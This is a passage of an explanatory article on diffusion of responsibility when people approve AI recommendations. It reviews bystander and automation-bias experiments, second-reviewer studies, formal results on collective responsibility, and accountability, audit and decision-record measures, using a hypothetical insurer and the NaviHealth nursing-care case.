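# Named accountability and audit as remedies for diffusion of responsibility in AI-assisted decisions

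## What is diffusion of responsibility, and how does it arise when people approve AI output?

Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's sense of duty to act or check when others, or a machine, seem to share that duty. Social psychologists first studied it in bystanders to emergencies. It has become a practical problem in offices because so many organisations now make AI-assisted decisions, in which an AI system proposes an outcome or action and a person approves, changes or rejects it. The approver is the person whose approval lets the proposal take effect.

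Loan applications, job applications and insurance claims can all be handled this way. The approver is there to catch the system's mistakes, but an approver who believes that the system has already done the checking, or that a colleague will do it later, may approve the proposal without checking it. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, describe this rubber-stamping in fields as different as scientific research and defence. An organisation's three main measures against it are to put one person's name to each decision, audit a random sample of approvals, and review the pattern of each person's approvals over time.

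### The seizure experiment

The classic evidence comes from Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They recruited 72 psychology students at New York University for what they called a discussion of the personal problems of college life. Each student sat alone in a room with headphones and a microphone. Only one microphone was live at a time, so nobody could interrupt or confer.

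The other voices were all recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked, and fell silent 125 seconds into it. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure, and ended the session after six minutes. They varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

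| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the voice cut out | Time to report (seconds) | Chance that at least one bystander reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 | 84% |

Every student who thought they were alone with the victim eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. The groups were small (31% of 13 is four people), so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the effect of group size on speed was statistically clear.

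The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for the chance that at least one bystander helps the victim. If each of n bystanders has a chance P of helping by a given time, that chance is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. It is 85% with one bystander and about 84% (1 − 0.69⁵) with five who each have a 31% chance of helping. So by the time the voice cut out, the four extra people had not improved the victim's chance of getting help. Earlier in the fit, they had lowered that chance. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander had helped in about half the cases, and a group of five had helped in none.

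Darley and Latané give three reasons why a person might not act when others are present. Everyone present shares the duty to act, so it falls on no one in particular. They also share the blame for doing nothing, and each person's part of it may be small. And when people cannot see what the others are doing, each can assume that "somebody else must be doing something."

Indifference does not seem to explain why some students failed to help. Those who stayed in their rooms often had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Measures of traits such as alienation and Machiavellianism did not predict who would help. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but had not been influenced by them, which the timings contradict. If a manager asks approvers whether they rely on one another or on the software, they may well say no,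 sincerely but mistakenly.

Approving AI output differs from the experiment, where the seizure was loud and every student knew that something was wrong. A wrong AI proposal usually looks just like a right one until someone opens the file.

### Neighbouring concepts

Writers on AI oversight often treat diffusion of responsibility and several related ideas as the same thing, though these ideas call for different remedies.

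Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when it is shared and individual contributions cannot be told apart. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, define it relative to the effort a person puts into the same task alone, and ask whether it also happens when the teammate is a robot. It is well documented among people. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, individual effort in the largest groups was roughly 30% lower than among people working independently. An approver can behave like a bystander, who may not act at all, by clicking "approve" without opening the file, or like a loafer, who acts less thoroughly, by opening it and skimming.

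Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, and so missing what it misses (an omission error) or following it when it is wrong (a commission error). Suppose an insurer's AI tool fails to notice that a policy had lapsed. A reviewer who pays the claim because there was no warning makes an omission error. If the tool wrongly reports a lapse and the reviewer denies the claim despite a renewal receipt in the file, the reviewer has made a commission error.

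Automation bias can have a large effect. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recount a 1992 flight-simulator study of an engine fire. When an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine, 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. Jovchevski et al. distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the evidence that contradicts the machine, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence but defer to the machine anyway. Both forms require the contradicting evidence to be within reach, and for the same reason they exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload. If an employer gives people twenty seconds per case, the schedule causes the resulting mistakes, and putting more pressure on the approver will not prevent them.

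Diffusion of responsibility concerns whose job a person thinks the checking is. It differs from automation bias, which concerns what they accept as evidence, and either can occur without the other. A reviewer may feel fully responsible for a claim and still trust the tool too much. Another may approve a proposal from a tool they think is mediocre because they expect the appeals department to correct any mistakes.

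The problem of many hands arises after something has gone wrong, when people look for whoever is at fault. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in the modern state, where so many people contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) extends this analysis to machine learning, where the work runs from formulating the problem to monitoring the deployed model, and it is extremely difficult to trace who was responsible for what.

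A common excuse under these conditions is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that this is often true in a large organisation, because staff are interchangeable. But if it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, and then nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. An approver who says that any colleague would have approved the same claim may be right, but that doesn't excuse the approval.

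To say that there is a responsibility gap is a stronger claim than to say that responsibility is diffused, because it means that nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines create such gaps because their makers and operators cannot, in principle, predict what the machines will do, and it is unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee. Some philosophers reply that AI instead leaves many people who each bear some responsibility. Matthias's argument is weaker when a person must approve each output than when a machine acts on its own, because the approver doesn't need to predict the tool's behaviour in general. The approver only needs to compare one recommendation with one file, provided they have the file, enough time and the authority to reject the recommendation.

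### When the other party is a machine

Darley and Latané's students believed that other people were listening. The most direct early evidence on whether a machine has the same effect is an experiment by Skitka in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it missed six of the 100 events. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

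Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed (41%), while students without it overlooked 0.18 of the same events (3%). The aid also gave six false instructions. The instruments contradicted all six, but the students using the aid followed an average of 3.92.

Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain this well, because the students estimated its reliability at about 81%, well below the true figure, and still relied on it. The aid also improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others. This is a problem for anyone running an approval process, because total accuracy can rise while the human check becomes weakest in the cases it exists for.

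Afterwards the students rated statements such as "The AMA [the monitoring aid] allowed me to off-load responsibility for gauge events." Those who agreed more strongly tended to make more errors. The correlation was .44 for omission errors and .66 for commission errors, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

These results are consistent with diffusion of responsibility, but the study's design cannot establish that off-loading responsibility caused the errors. Skitka assigned the aid to some students and withheld it from others, so the difference between 2.44 and 0.18 is good evidence of the aid's effect. The study did not manipulate how responsible students felt. Students reported this at the end of the session, and someone who had noticed herself missing events might have blamed the aid. Confidence in the aid might also have caused both the off-loading and the errors,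 since students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more errors of each kind (.44 and .59). The figures also come from just 39 people.

However, more recent experiments found that people assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI than to one who works with another human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine a bank's lending team where something had gone wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and it was unclear who had caused it. In the first study, 302 participants imagined themselves on the team and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. Those with an AI teammate gave themselves 47.81, and those with a human teammate 40.81. Across four studies, the difference ranged from 7 to 14 points. The researchers attribute it to autonomy: people see the AI as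 bound by its instructions and the human as able to have chosen otherwise.

This result counts against the idea that people simply blame the machine, which would predict the opposite. But the scenarios were imaginary, and the researchers had not preregistered the studies. The ratings also measure blame after an error has come to light, not how carefully anyone checked beforehand, and a reviewer can skip a check and still feel terrible about it later.

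The number of options a system offers can also affect how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. An AI system let each participant choose from six, four, two or one of six possible actions and greyed out the rest. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two, four or six did not differ significantly from one another.

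Approvers can usually reject a recommendation, but that may not give them a real choice. The people with a single option could also reject it, and almost never did, since rejecting left the drone in trouble. Faas and colleagues suggest that refusal was a "pseudo-choice". A "reject" button in a claims office could be one too, if using it brings half an hour of forms and a complaint about the backlog. The approver has a real decision to make if rejecting a recommendation sends the claim to someone who will look at it properly.

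### An insurer with ten reviewers

In a hypothetical case, an insurer's AI tool makes recommendations on 4,000 claims a week, and 2% of them, or 80, are wrong. Ten reviewers handle 400 claims each and approve or reject every recommendation. On average, each reviewer sees eight wrong recommendations a week among 392 right ones.

Checking a claim properly takes five minutes, so checking 400 takes a little over 33 hours, which is most of a working week. A reviewer who does this will find a wrong recommendation about once every four hours. A reviewer who glances at each claim for a minute finishes in under seven hours and is right 98% of the time, even if they approve everything. On an ordinary day, the only visible difference between the two reviewers is that the second is faster.

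The insurer needs to know the catch rate, the share of wrong AI proposals that an approver rejects or corrects. At a catch rate of 50%, 40 of the 80 wrong decisions each week still reach customers. At zero, all 80 do, and the insurer is paying ten salaries for reviews that catch no errors.

A customer files a claim for a burst pipe in the kitchen. The tool classifies the damage as gradual and recommends denial, but the plumber's invoice, on page six of the file, describes a sudden break.

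Everyone involved in the decision has a sensible reason to think that somebody else has read page six. The team that built the tool tested it on past claims and considers a 2% error rate tolerable because a person reviews every recommendation. The reviewer knows that the tool passed its tests and that a customer with a good case can appeal. If the customer appeals, the clerk who opens the letter sees that a trained reviewer has already been through the file. The head of claims sees 4,000 completed reviews and no backlog.

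Only one of the ten reviewers has the duty to check this claim, because it sits in that reviewer's queue. For a single claim, responsibility spreads along the chain to the tool, its builders and the appeals clerk. But all ten reviewers share the duty to report problems with the tool. Suppose that the tool gets burst pipes wrong in general, and each reviewer notices one odd denial a week. Each may think that one denial is hardly worth an email and assume that a colleague has already mentioned the problem. Their situation is very close to that of Darley and Latané's students, who were in separate rooms, heard an ambiguous signal, and could not see what anyone else was doing.

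### The three measures

Adding another reviewer, the obvious response, also adds another person to rely on. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* tests whether two inspectors working in sequence each search less carefully than one working alone. The three measures considered here are instead meant to change the position of the person who already approves the output.

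Named accountability requires one identified person to be able to explain a given decision and to bear consequences for how they made it. It is meant to remove anonymity, and it assumes that people look more carefully when they expect to have to explain themselves, which psychologists have tested in experiments. Thompson recommends something similar for whole organisations. He would designate particular overseers to monitor an organisation's structure and correct its defects, so that everyone knows whom to hold responsible if they fail to do so.

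Naming the person who approved a decision has little effect if nobody ever reviews that decision. A random audit is a second, independent examination of approvals chosen by chance. Approvers otherwise know that a skipped check will almost certainly never be discovered, but under random audits, a reviewer who only glances at the burst-pipe claim cannot tell whether someone will reopen it.

Pattern review examines an approver's record over many decisions, such as approval rate, time per decision and accuracy of rejections, to find habits that no single case would reveal. An approver who takes 60 seconds on one claim may have checked it properly, since some claims are simple, but one who approves 400 in a row at that pace is unlikely to have checked them all properly. AI coding tools can produce such records because they repeatedly ask users for approval.

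## Would a second approver solve the problem?

Asking two people to approve the same decision is an old safeguard. Two radiologists often read the same mammogram, two nurses may calculate the same drug dose, and the EU's AI Act requires two people to verify some biometric identifications. How much safety the second person adds depends on how the first responds to having a second.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

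Suppose one reviewer misses 20% of an AI tool's errors. If a second reviewer is equally good and misses errors independently of the first, only 4% of errors will get past both (0.2 × 0.2). At the insurer, where 80 recommendations a week are wrong, one reviewer per claim would miss 16 errors a week, and two would miss about three.

If each reviewer has a catch rate of c, the pair's catch rate is 1 − (1 − c)². This is Darley and Latané's bystander formula with two bystanders, and it has the same weakness, because c may fall when a second person is added.

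| Catch rate of each reviewer | Catch rate of the pair | Errors missed per week, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 3 |
| 70% | 91% | 7 |
| 60% | 84% | 13 |
| 55% | 80% | 16 |
| 50% | 75% | 20 |

If the share of errors each reviewer catches falls from 80% to about 55%, the two together do no better than one careful reviewer. If it falls further, the insurer pays for two reviewers who together catch fewer errors than one careful reviewer would.

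This can happen even when reviewers are diligent. If a second reviewer must check every claim, each of the insurer's ten reviewers has 800 claims a week instead of 400. At five minutes a claim, that would take 67 hours, so unless the insurer hires more people, each check shrinks to two and a half minutes.

The multiplication also fails if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The value of a second review depends on how often the second reviewer catches an error that the first missed. If the evidence is on page six and neither reviewer reads past page three, the second review adds nothing. Two reviewers who both read the tool's recommendation before opening the file will probably miss some of the same errors.

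### Two people watching the same system

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested whether people relax when someone else is also checking. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, worked in a simulated chemical plant control room. One of their three simultaneous tasks was to verify an automatic controller's diagnoses by opening two readings for each. Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner who they believed was verifying the same diagnoses at the next workstation, and the experimenters told them that only the pair's joint result would count. The controller never made a mistake, so the study measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

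People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses (78%), while those with a partner each checked 85 (59%). If two people had each kept up the solo rate and chosen independently what to check, they would have covered about 95% between them. The pairs covered 125 (87%), not significantly more than one person alone.

With so few participants, that result doesn't rule out a modest gain, but the trend over the 48-minute session was discouraging. The pairs were clearly ahead for the first eight minutes but then lost most of their lead. Solo participants checked slightly more as time went on, while paired participants checked slightly less. The two groups reported similar motivation.

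Larger groups could do worse still. The paper recounts a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who supposed that each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three would still be more reliable than one person, but bigger crews would eventually be less reliable. If one reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each added colleague lowers everyone's individual rate by 15 percentage points, two or three reviewers would together catch about 88%, four would catch 82%, and five only 67%.

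Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants again cross-checked an automated system while doing other work, either alone or with a partner. It added a comparison between partners who understood that only the team's performance would be evaluated and partners who expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment.

Members of pairs judged only as a team made significantly fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. Even when Cymek combined both members' results, these pairs did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback made about as many checks and found about as many failures as people working alone, so their pairs did have an advantage over one person.

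If the insurer's reviewers reacted like the first group, each would catch 60% of errors instead of 80%, a 25% drop, and the pair would catch 84%. Together they would catch about three more errors a week than one reviewer working alone, for twice the work.

The remedy was mild, since participants expected feedback but had not received any while they worked. It is unclear whether that expectation would last through months of routine claims. Feedback also requires someone to find the errors each reviewer missed, which a claims office won't know about unless it checks.

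An older experiment also found no benefit from a second person, although its design makes the reason harder to identify. In the second study of the NASA report, Skitka had 144 students use the flight simulator with the fallible monitoring aid, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. Both members of a pair had to watch for events, but only the "pilot" could press the buttons. The "co-pilot" also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which simulated a real co-pilot's other duties.

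On average, the students overlooked 1.85 of the six events that the aid missed and followed 3.25 of its six false instructions. Neither having a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a significant difference to either figure. Explaining the two kinds of error to students beforehand reduced the number of false instructions they followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they overlooked just as many events.

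Skitka counted each crew's errors and did not track who had looked at what. The co-pilots may have loafed, been distracted by the multiplication, or noticed problems and failed to tell the pilot in time. The distinction may not matter much to an employer. A colleague who gives second approvals while handling her own claims is in much the same position as the co-pilot.

### One check after another

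In offices, the second approver usually starts after the first has finished, and can often see what the first decided. Cymek and Manzey tested whether seeing the first decision matters in *Sequential human redundancy* (2022), which *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* summarises. Their participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. When the second checker could not see the first one's verdicts, neither of them loafed. When the second checker could see the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, they verified far less and missed more defects. They did not put the time they saved into the other tasks. Even so, the pairs in both experiments found more defects than people working alone.

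How carefully a second approver checks seems to depend on how reliable the first one is. Conte and Jacobs's *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997) found that people doing a proofreading-style task spent less time on a document and missed more errors if a highly reliable colleague had already reviewed it, but not if the colleague was less reliable.

This is awkward for anyone overseeing AI, because an approver is already a second checker who can see the verdict of a very reliable first one. Cymek and colleagues tested almost this arrangement in *Lean back or lean in?*, using a robot arm that appeared to inspect circuit boards. About half of the 42 students in the analysis searched for defects on boards the robot had already marked, while the others searched unmarked boards alone. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, and then it missed five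 defects.

Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, and students working alone found 4.2. The two groups spent about the same time on each board and examined about the same amount of its surface. Both said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that the students working after the robot were looking without really taking in what they saw. If so, a manager who tracked only the time spent on each file would not notice the problem.

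Another possible explanation is that the students working with the robot were out of practice. They had not needed to find any defects before the robot began to fail, while the solo students had been finding them all session. An approver who sees eight wrong recommendations in 400 is out of practice too. Even so, the robot and student together found about 22 of the 24 defects in the last quarter, more than the 19 or so that solo students found in a typical quarter.

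Double checking seems to work better when people have nothing else to do. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, participants searched simulated mammograms for rare hidden letters. The first experiment analyzed results from 60 people, and the second inspector in each pair could not see the first one's marks. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two solo inspectors working independently.

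In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partners. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, but this was not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds spent by people working alone. When the marks stopped appearing in the final quarter, the pairs still found 67% of the targets, compared with 36% for solo inspectors.

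These results show that a second checker can be useful. Cymek suggests that the lighter workload may explain why people loafed less here than in the chemical-plant studies. The task was also so hard that one person missed most of the targets, which left plenty for a second to find. A claims reviewer with a quota and a tool that is right 98% of the time probably works in conditions closer to those of the chemical-plant studies than to those of the mammogram task.

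The pairs also raised more false alarms, about 3 per session in the first experiment compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors, and 4.3 compared with 1.6 in the second. This could be a problem at the insurer, where 3,920 recommendations a week are right. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of these, and either can stop a claim, adding a second reviewer raises wrong rejections from 39 to about 78 a week. Some studies of real mammography found that a second reader detected slightly more cancers, some found no difference, and one found that the extra false alarms outweighed the benefit.

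### A proof about shared decisions

These experiments measure effort and errors, whereas logicians have studied whether people can decide something together without dividing the responsibility for it. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) considers decisions that people make in turn, each knowing what the others have already done. A person is *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if, at some point before it, they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. A procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if it can end with two or more people responsible in this sense.

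Suppose the insurer's tool recommends paying a claim. Ana reviews it first, then Ben, and the insurer pays only if both approve.

| What happens | Outcome | Who could have guaranteed the other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ana approves, Ben approves | Paid | Ana and Ben |
| Ana approves, Ben rejects | Refused | Ben |
| Ana rejects | Refused | Nobody |

If the insurer pays a fraudulent claim, Ana and Ben are both responsible, and each can point out that the other could have stopped it. If Ana wrongly rejects a claim, neither is responsible, because Ben never had a say and Ana could not have guaranteed payment by approving the claim, since Ben might have rejected it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call this a responsibility gap. They find the same gap in US states where a clemency board and the governor must both agree to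 spare a condemned prisoner.

The insurer can eliminate both problems by making Ben's decision final, whatever Ana advises. Ben is then a *dictator*, which in this theory means someone who can secure any possible outcome from the start, regardless of what others do. Naumov and Tao prove that any two-person procedure without diffusion must have a dictator.

Whoever makes the last real choice is responsible for the outcome, because they could have chosen differently. That person is solely responsible only if nobody else had the power to force a different outcome earlier. Ana has that power over payments as long as her rejection is final.

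Sending the file back and forth between the two approvers doesn't help. Naumov and Tao show that if a procedure has no diffusion, every possible course of events reaches a point where one person can choose any outcome. The two approvers are in effect racing to reach such a point first. This race is a finite game in which each player sees the other's moves and one of them must win, so one player can always force a win. That player could therefore secure any outcome from the start, which makes them a dictator.

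With more than two people, a procedure that avoids diffusion must be an *elected dictatorship*, in which the group's earlier choices leave one person to decide alone. For example, a supervisor might send each claim to either Ana or Ben, whose decision is final. Nobody is a dictator at the start, since the supervisor can't guarantee a payment and neither reviewer can be sure of getting the claim. But whoever gets it is solely responsible for the outcome. The insurer's ten reviewers, each with their own queue, already work this way.

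Responsibility can still be diffused when one party is a dictator, meaning that it can secure either outcome alone. Under the US Constitution, Congress (treated as a single person) is a dictator because it can drop a bill or pass it over a veto. Yet if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

The theorems don't apply when people vote simultaneously. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote on paper ballots avoids diffusion without a dictator. But with three or more voters, it avoids diffusion because no single voter could have guaranteed a different result, which leaves nobody responsible. Ana and Ben would gain nothing by voting simultaneously, because if payment needs both votes, each could still have blocked it.

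This notion of responsibility depends on power, regardless of effort or knowledge. Ben is equally responsible for a payment whether he studied the file for half an hour or clicked "approve" after two seconds. He is also responsible if the crucial invoice never reached his screen, because he could still have clicked "reject". Whether it would be fair to blame him is a separate question. The people in the model know how others have voted, but the model doesn't represent whether they know the facts of the claim.

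The theorems also don't predict how many errors people will catch. If Ben has the final say and approves everything, responsibility isn't diffused, but he catches no errors. Cymek's pairs with individual feedback outperformed one person even though they shared the task. The proof is a good reason to settle who has the final say, but it gives little support for abolishing second checks.

### When a second approver adds safety

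A second approver is most useful when their judgement is independent, so the insurer can have them record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's. The evidence for this is mixed. Hiding the first verdict prevented loafing among people with several tasks but made little difference to what pairs found in the simulated mammograms. Hiding a colleague's verdict also isn't enough if both reviewers start by reading the tool's recommendation. In the burst-pipe case, both would open the file expecting gradual damage. One of them could instead read the file and reach a conclusion before seeing the recommendation.

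The insurer should also record each reviewer's results separately and tell each reviewer which errors they missed. This change has the most direct experimental support of those considered here, because Cymek compared pairs with and without individual feedback. Recording only "approved by two reviewers" recreates the condition in which her pairs did no better than one person.

Giving the two reviewers different tasks may also help. Earlier research on social loafing found that people slacken more when their contributions duplicate someone else's. One reviewer could check whether the policy covered the date of the damage, and the other whether the evidence supports the stated cause. The reviewer checking why the pipe burst would then have less reason to assume that someone else had read the plumber's invoice. But each question would have only one checker, so the insurer would give up the 96%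 that two independent checks of the same thing could achieve. None of these experiments compared divided tasks with duplicated ones.

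## What must be true before a named person can answer for a decision?

If an insurer gives one reviewer the final say over a claim, it can put that reviewer's name on the result and hold them to account for it. This is fair only if the reviewer could have known the decision was wrong and could have decided differently. Many failures are ones that no reviewer can prevent, so holding a reviewer to account is useful only for the rest.

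### What a name can attach to

A name can attach to a single decision, to a system or workflow, or to a senior role. At the insurer, the named person might be the reviewer who approved the burst-pipe denial, a manager who owns the AI tool and the review process around it, or the head of claims.

| Name attached to | Failures this person can prevent | Failures out of their reach |
|---|---|---|
| A single decision (the reviewer) | Skipping a check, ignoring the plumber's invoice | A tool that misreads burst pipes in general, a quota that leaves one minute per claim |
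| A system or workflow (the tool's owner) | Repeated errors of one kind, files that reach reviewers with pages missing | One reviewer's lapse on a Tuesday afternoon, a hiring freeze |
| A senior role (the head of claims) | Too few reviewers, targets that reward speed, use of the tool on claims it handles badly | An error in one particular claim out of 4,000 |

Suppose again that the tool gets burst pipes wrong and each of the ten reviewers notices one odd denial a week. Naming the reviewers makes each of them answerable for a separate claim, but gives none of them the job of spotting the pattern. A named owner who receives all ten reports can see the pattern and stop using the tool for water damage. The overseers Thompson would appoint to correct an organisation's defects belong at the owner's level.

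Naming only the head of claims has the opposite weakness. She can't read 4,000 files a week. If hers is the only name on the files, reviewers who skip the checks can expect that nobody will trace their errors to them.

With three names, each person could blame the other two, which would bring back the diffusion that naming was meant to prevent. The risk is smaller if each person answers for something different. The reviewer answers for whether she read the file, the owner for whether the tool suited that kind of claim, and the head of claims for whether the reviewer had time to read it.

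### Four conditions for the reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when a person who oversees an AI system can actually reduce its risks. They propose four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation they are deciding on.
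- **Self-control:** the person can choose any available course of action and follow through with it.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do what the role is for.

On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, whatever their intentions. A reviewer who has the invoice, the time to read it and the authority to reject the denial, but doesn't care, is responsible for the wrong decision even though she is useless as a safeguard. A reviewer who cares but never receives the invoice is just as useless as a safeguard, but isn't responsible. Naming reviewers might make careless ones more careful, which experiments would need to test, but it can't supply a missing invoice.

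Sterz and colleagues also list factors that help or hinder each condition. They expect that feeling accountable helps with epistemic access and self-control, and that it could improve or worsen a person's intentions. They list no effect on causal power, which the employer has to provide.

The insurer's reviewer seems to have causal power because she has a "reject" button. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options, including unattractive ones, from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. If the tool reprocesses a rejected recommendation and issues the same denial, her button is a pseudo-option. If each rejection requires half an hour of forms, she still has causal power on this definition, but rejecting all eight wrong recommendations in a week would take four hours, on top of the 33 she needs for checking. In a 40-hour week, that leaves under three hours for everything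 else, including the forms for any correct recommendation she rejects by mistake.

She has epistemic access to the burst-pipe claim if her screen shows the whole file and she has the five minutes a proper check takes. She loses it if the screen shows only the tool's summary, or if her quota allows one minute per claim and the invoice is on page six. She doesn't need to understand how the model works internally, since Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the task. Knowing that the tool tends to mistake sudden breaks for gradual damage would help her see what to check.

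Sterz and colleagues note that sleep deprivation and intoxication can undermine self-control, but so can the job itself. They describe a person whose job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. A reviewer who finds one error every four hours is in a similar position. The self-control condition is hard to judge from outside, because a bored reviewer and a lazy one can leave the same record of approvals.

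A claims reviewer's intentions depend partly on what the insurer rewards. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must recruit the best candidates and also guard against unfair hiring, but can correct unfairness only by interviewing people who look weaker on paper. A reviewer whose bonus depends on closing claims quickly has a similar conflict.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a European Data Protection Supervisor paper, describes a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had stated those interests.

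### A usable decision record

Months later, it is hard to establish whether a reviewer met these conditions unless someone recorded the circumstances at the time. An entry such as "approved by Ana, 14:32" supplies a name and little else. For the burst-pipe claim, a more useful record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who decided | Ana, claims reviewer, authorised to reject any recommendation |
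| What she saw | Full nine-page file, then the tool's recommendation to deny the claim for gradual damage |
| Her view before seeing the recommendation | Sudden break, pay |
| What she checked | Policy dates, photographs, plumber's invoice |
| Decision and reason | Rejected the denial, because the invoice describes a sudden break |
| Time spent | Six minutes |
| Who takes over | Ben, if Ana is away; he still needs to confirm the repair date |

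The record of what Ana saw protects her as well as exposing her. If the invoice had never reached the file, the record would show that she was not at fault and suggest that whoever manages the documents was.

The EDPS suggests asking people for their own decision before showing them the system's, where time allows, because comparing the two makes automation bias easier to detect. If the record shows that Ana often starts with "pay" and switches to "deny" once she sees the tool's answer, the insurer can investigate why. Without her first answer, the insurer would see only that she and the tool agreed.

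The circuit-board experiment showed that time spent is weaker evidence than it looks. Ana could have read the file in six minutes, but that doesn't prove she did.

The insurer should ask a reviewer for her reasons whether she approves or rejects a recommendation. Sterz and colleagues warn that if people must file a report only when they override the system, they may let a wrong output stand because they expect to struggle to justify the override. If writing a reason takes 30 seconds, doing so for 400 claims a week adds three hours and 20 minutes of work. Software can record the time and the documents displayed, so that the reviewer writes only what she checked and why she decided as she did.

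The entry about who takes over is easy to neglect. If Ana goes on leave with a claim half checked, Ben needs to know that the claim is now his and which checks she hasn't done. Otherwise he may reasonably assume she did them all.

### The moral crumple zone

A name on every decision can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a highly automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. She takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the operator's expense. An organisation may create one deliberately or by accident.

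One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped part of the cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. The backup supply couldn't reach the reactor because someone had left another valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed its position. The operators misread the situation from their instruments, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

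Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they had no direct reading of the cooling-water level in the control room, so they had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had known about problems with the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also directed workers to test valves and document the tests in ways that saved time and money. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had causal power, since they could turn off the pumps, but lacked the epistemic access to use it well.

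The same thing could happen to an insurance reviewer. Her name is on the denial, so an investigation can start with her. It is cheaper for the insurer if it also ends with her, because retraining one reviewer costs less than replacing the tool or hiring five more people.

### Nursing care and the 1% target

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, investigated a system of this kind at NaviHealth. The company manages care for private insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US public insurance programme for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days of nursing-home care a patient will need by comparing the patient with records of six million others. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020.

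Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was a patient before that purchase. The algorithm estimated that she would need 16.6 days of care. On the 17th day, her insurer, a client of NaviHealth, stopped paying, although her medical notes showed that she couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

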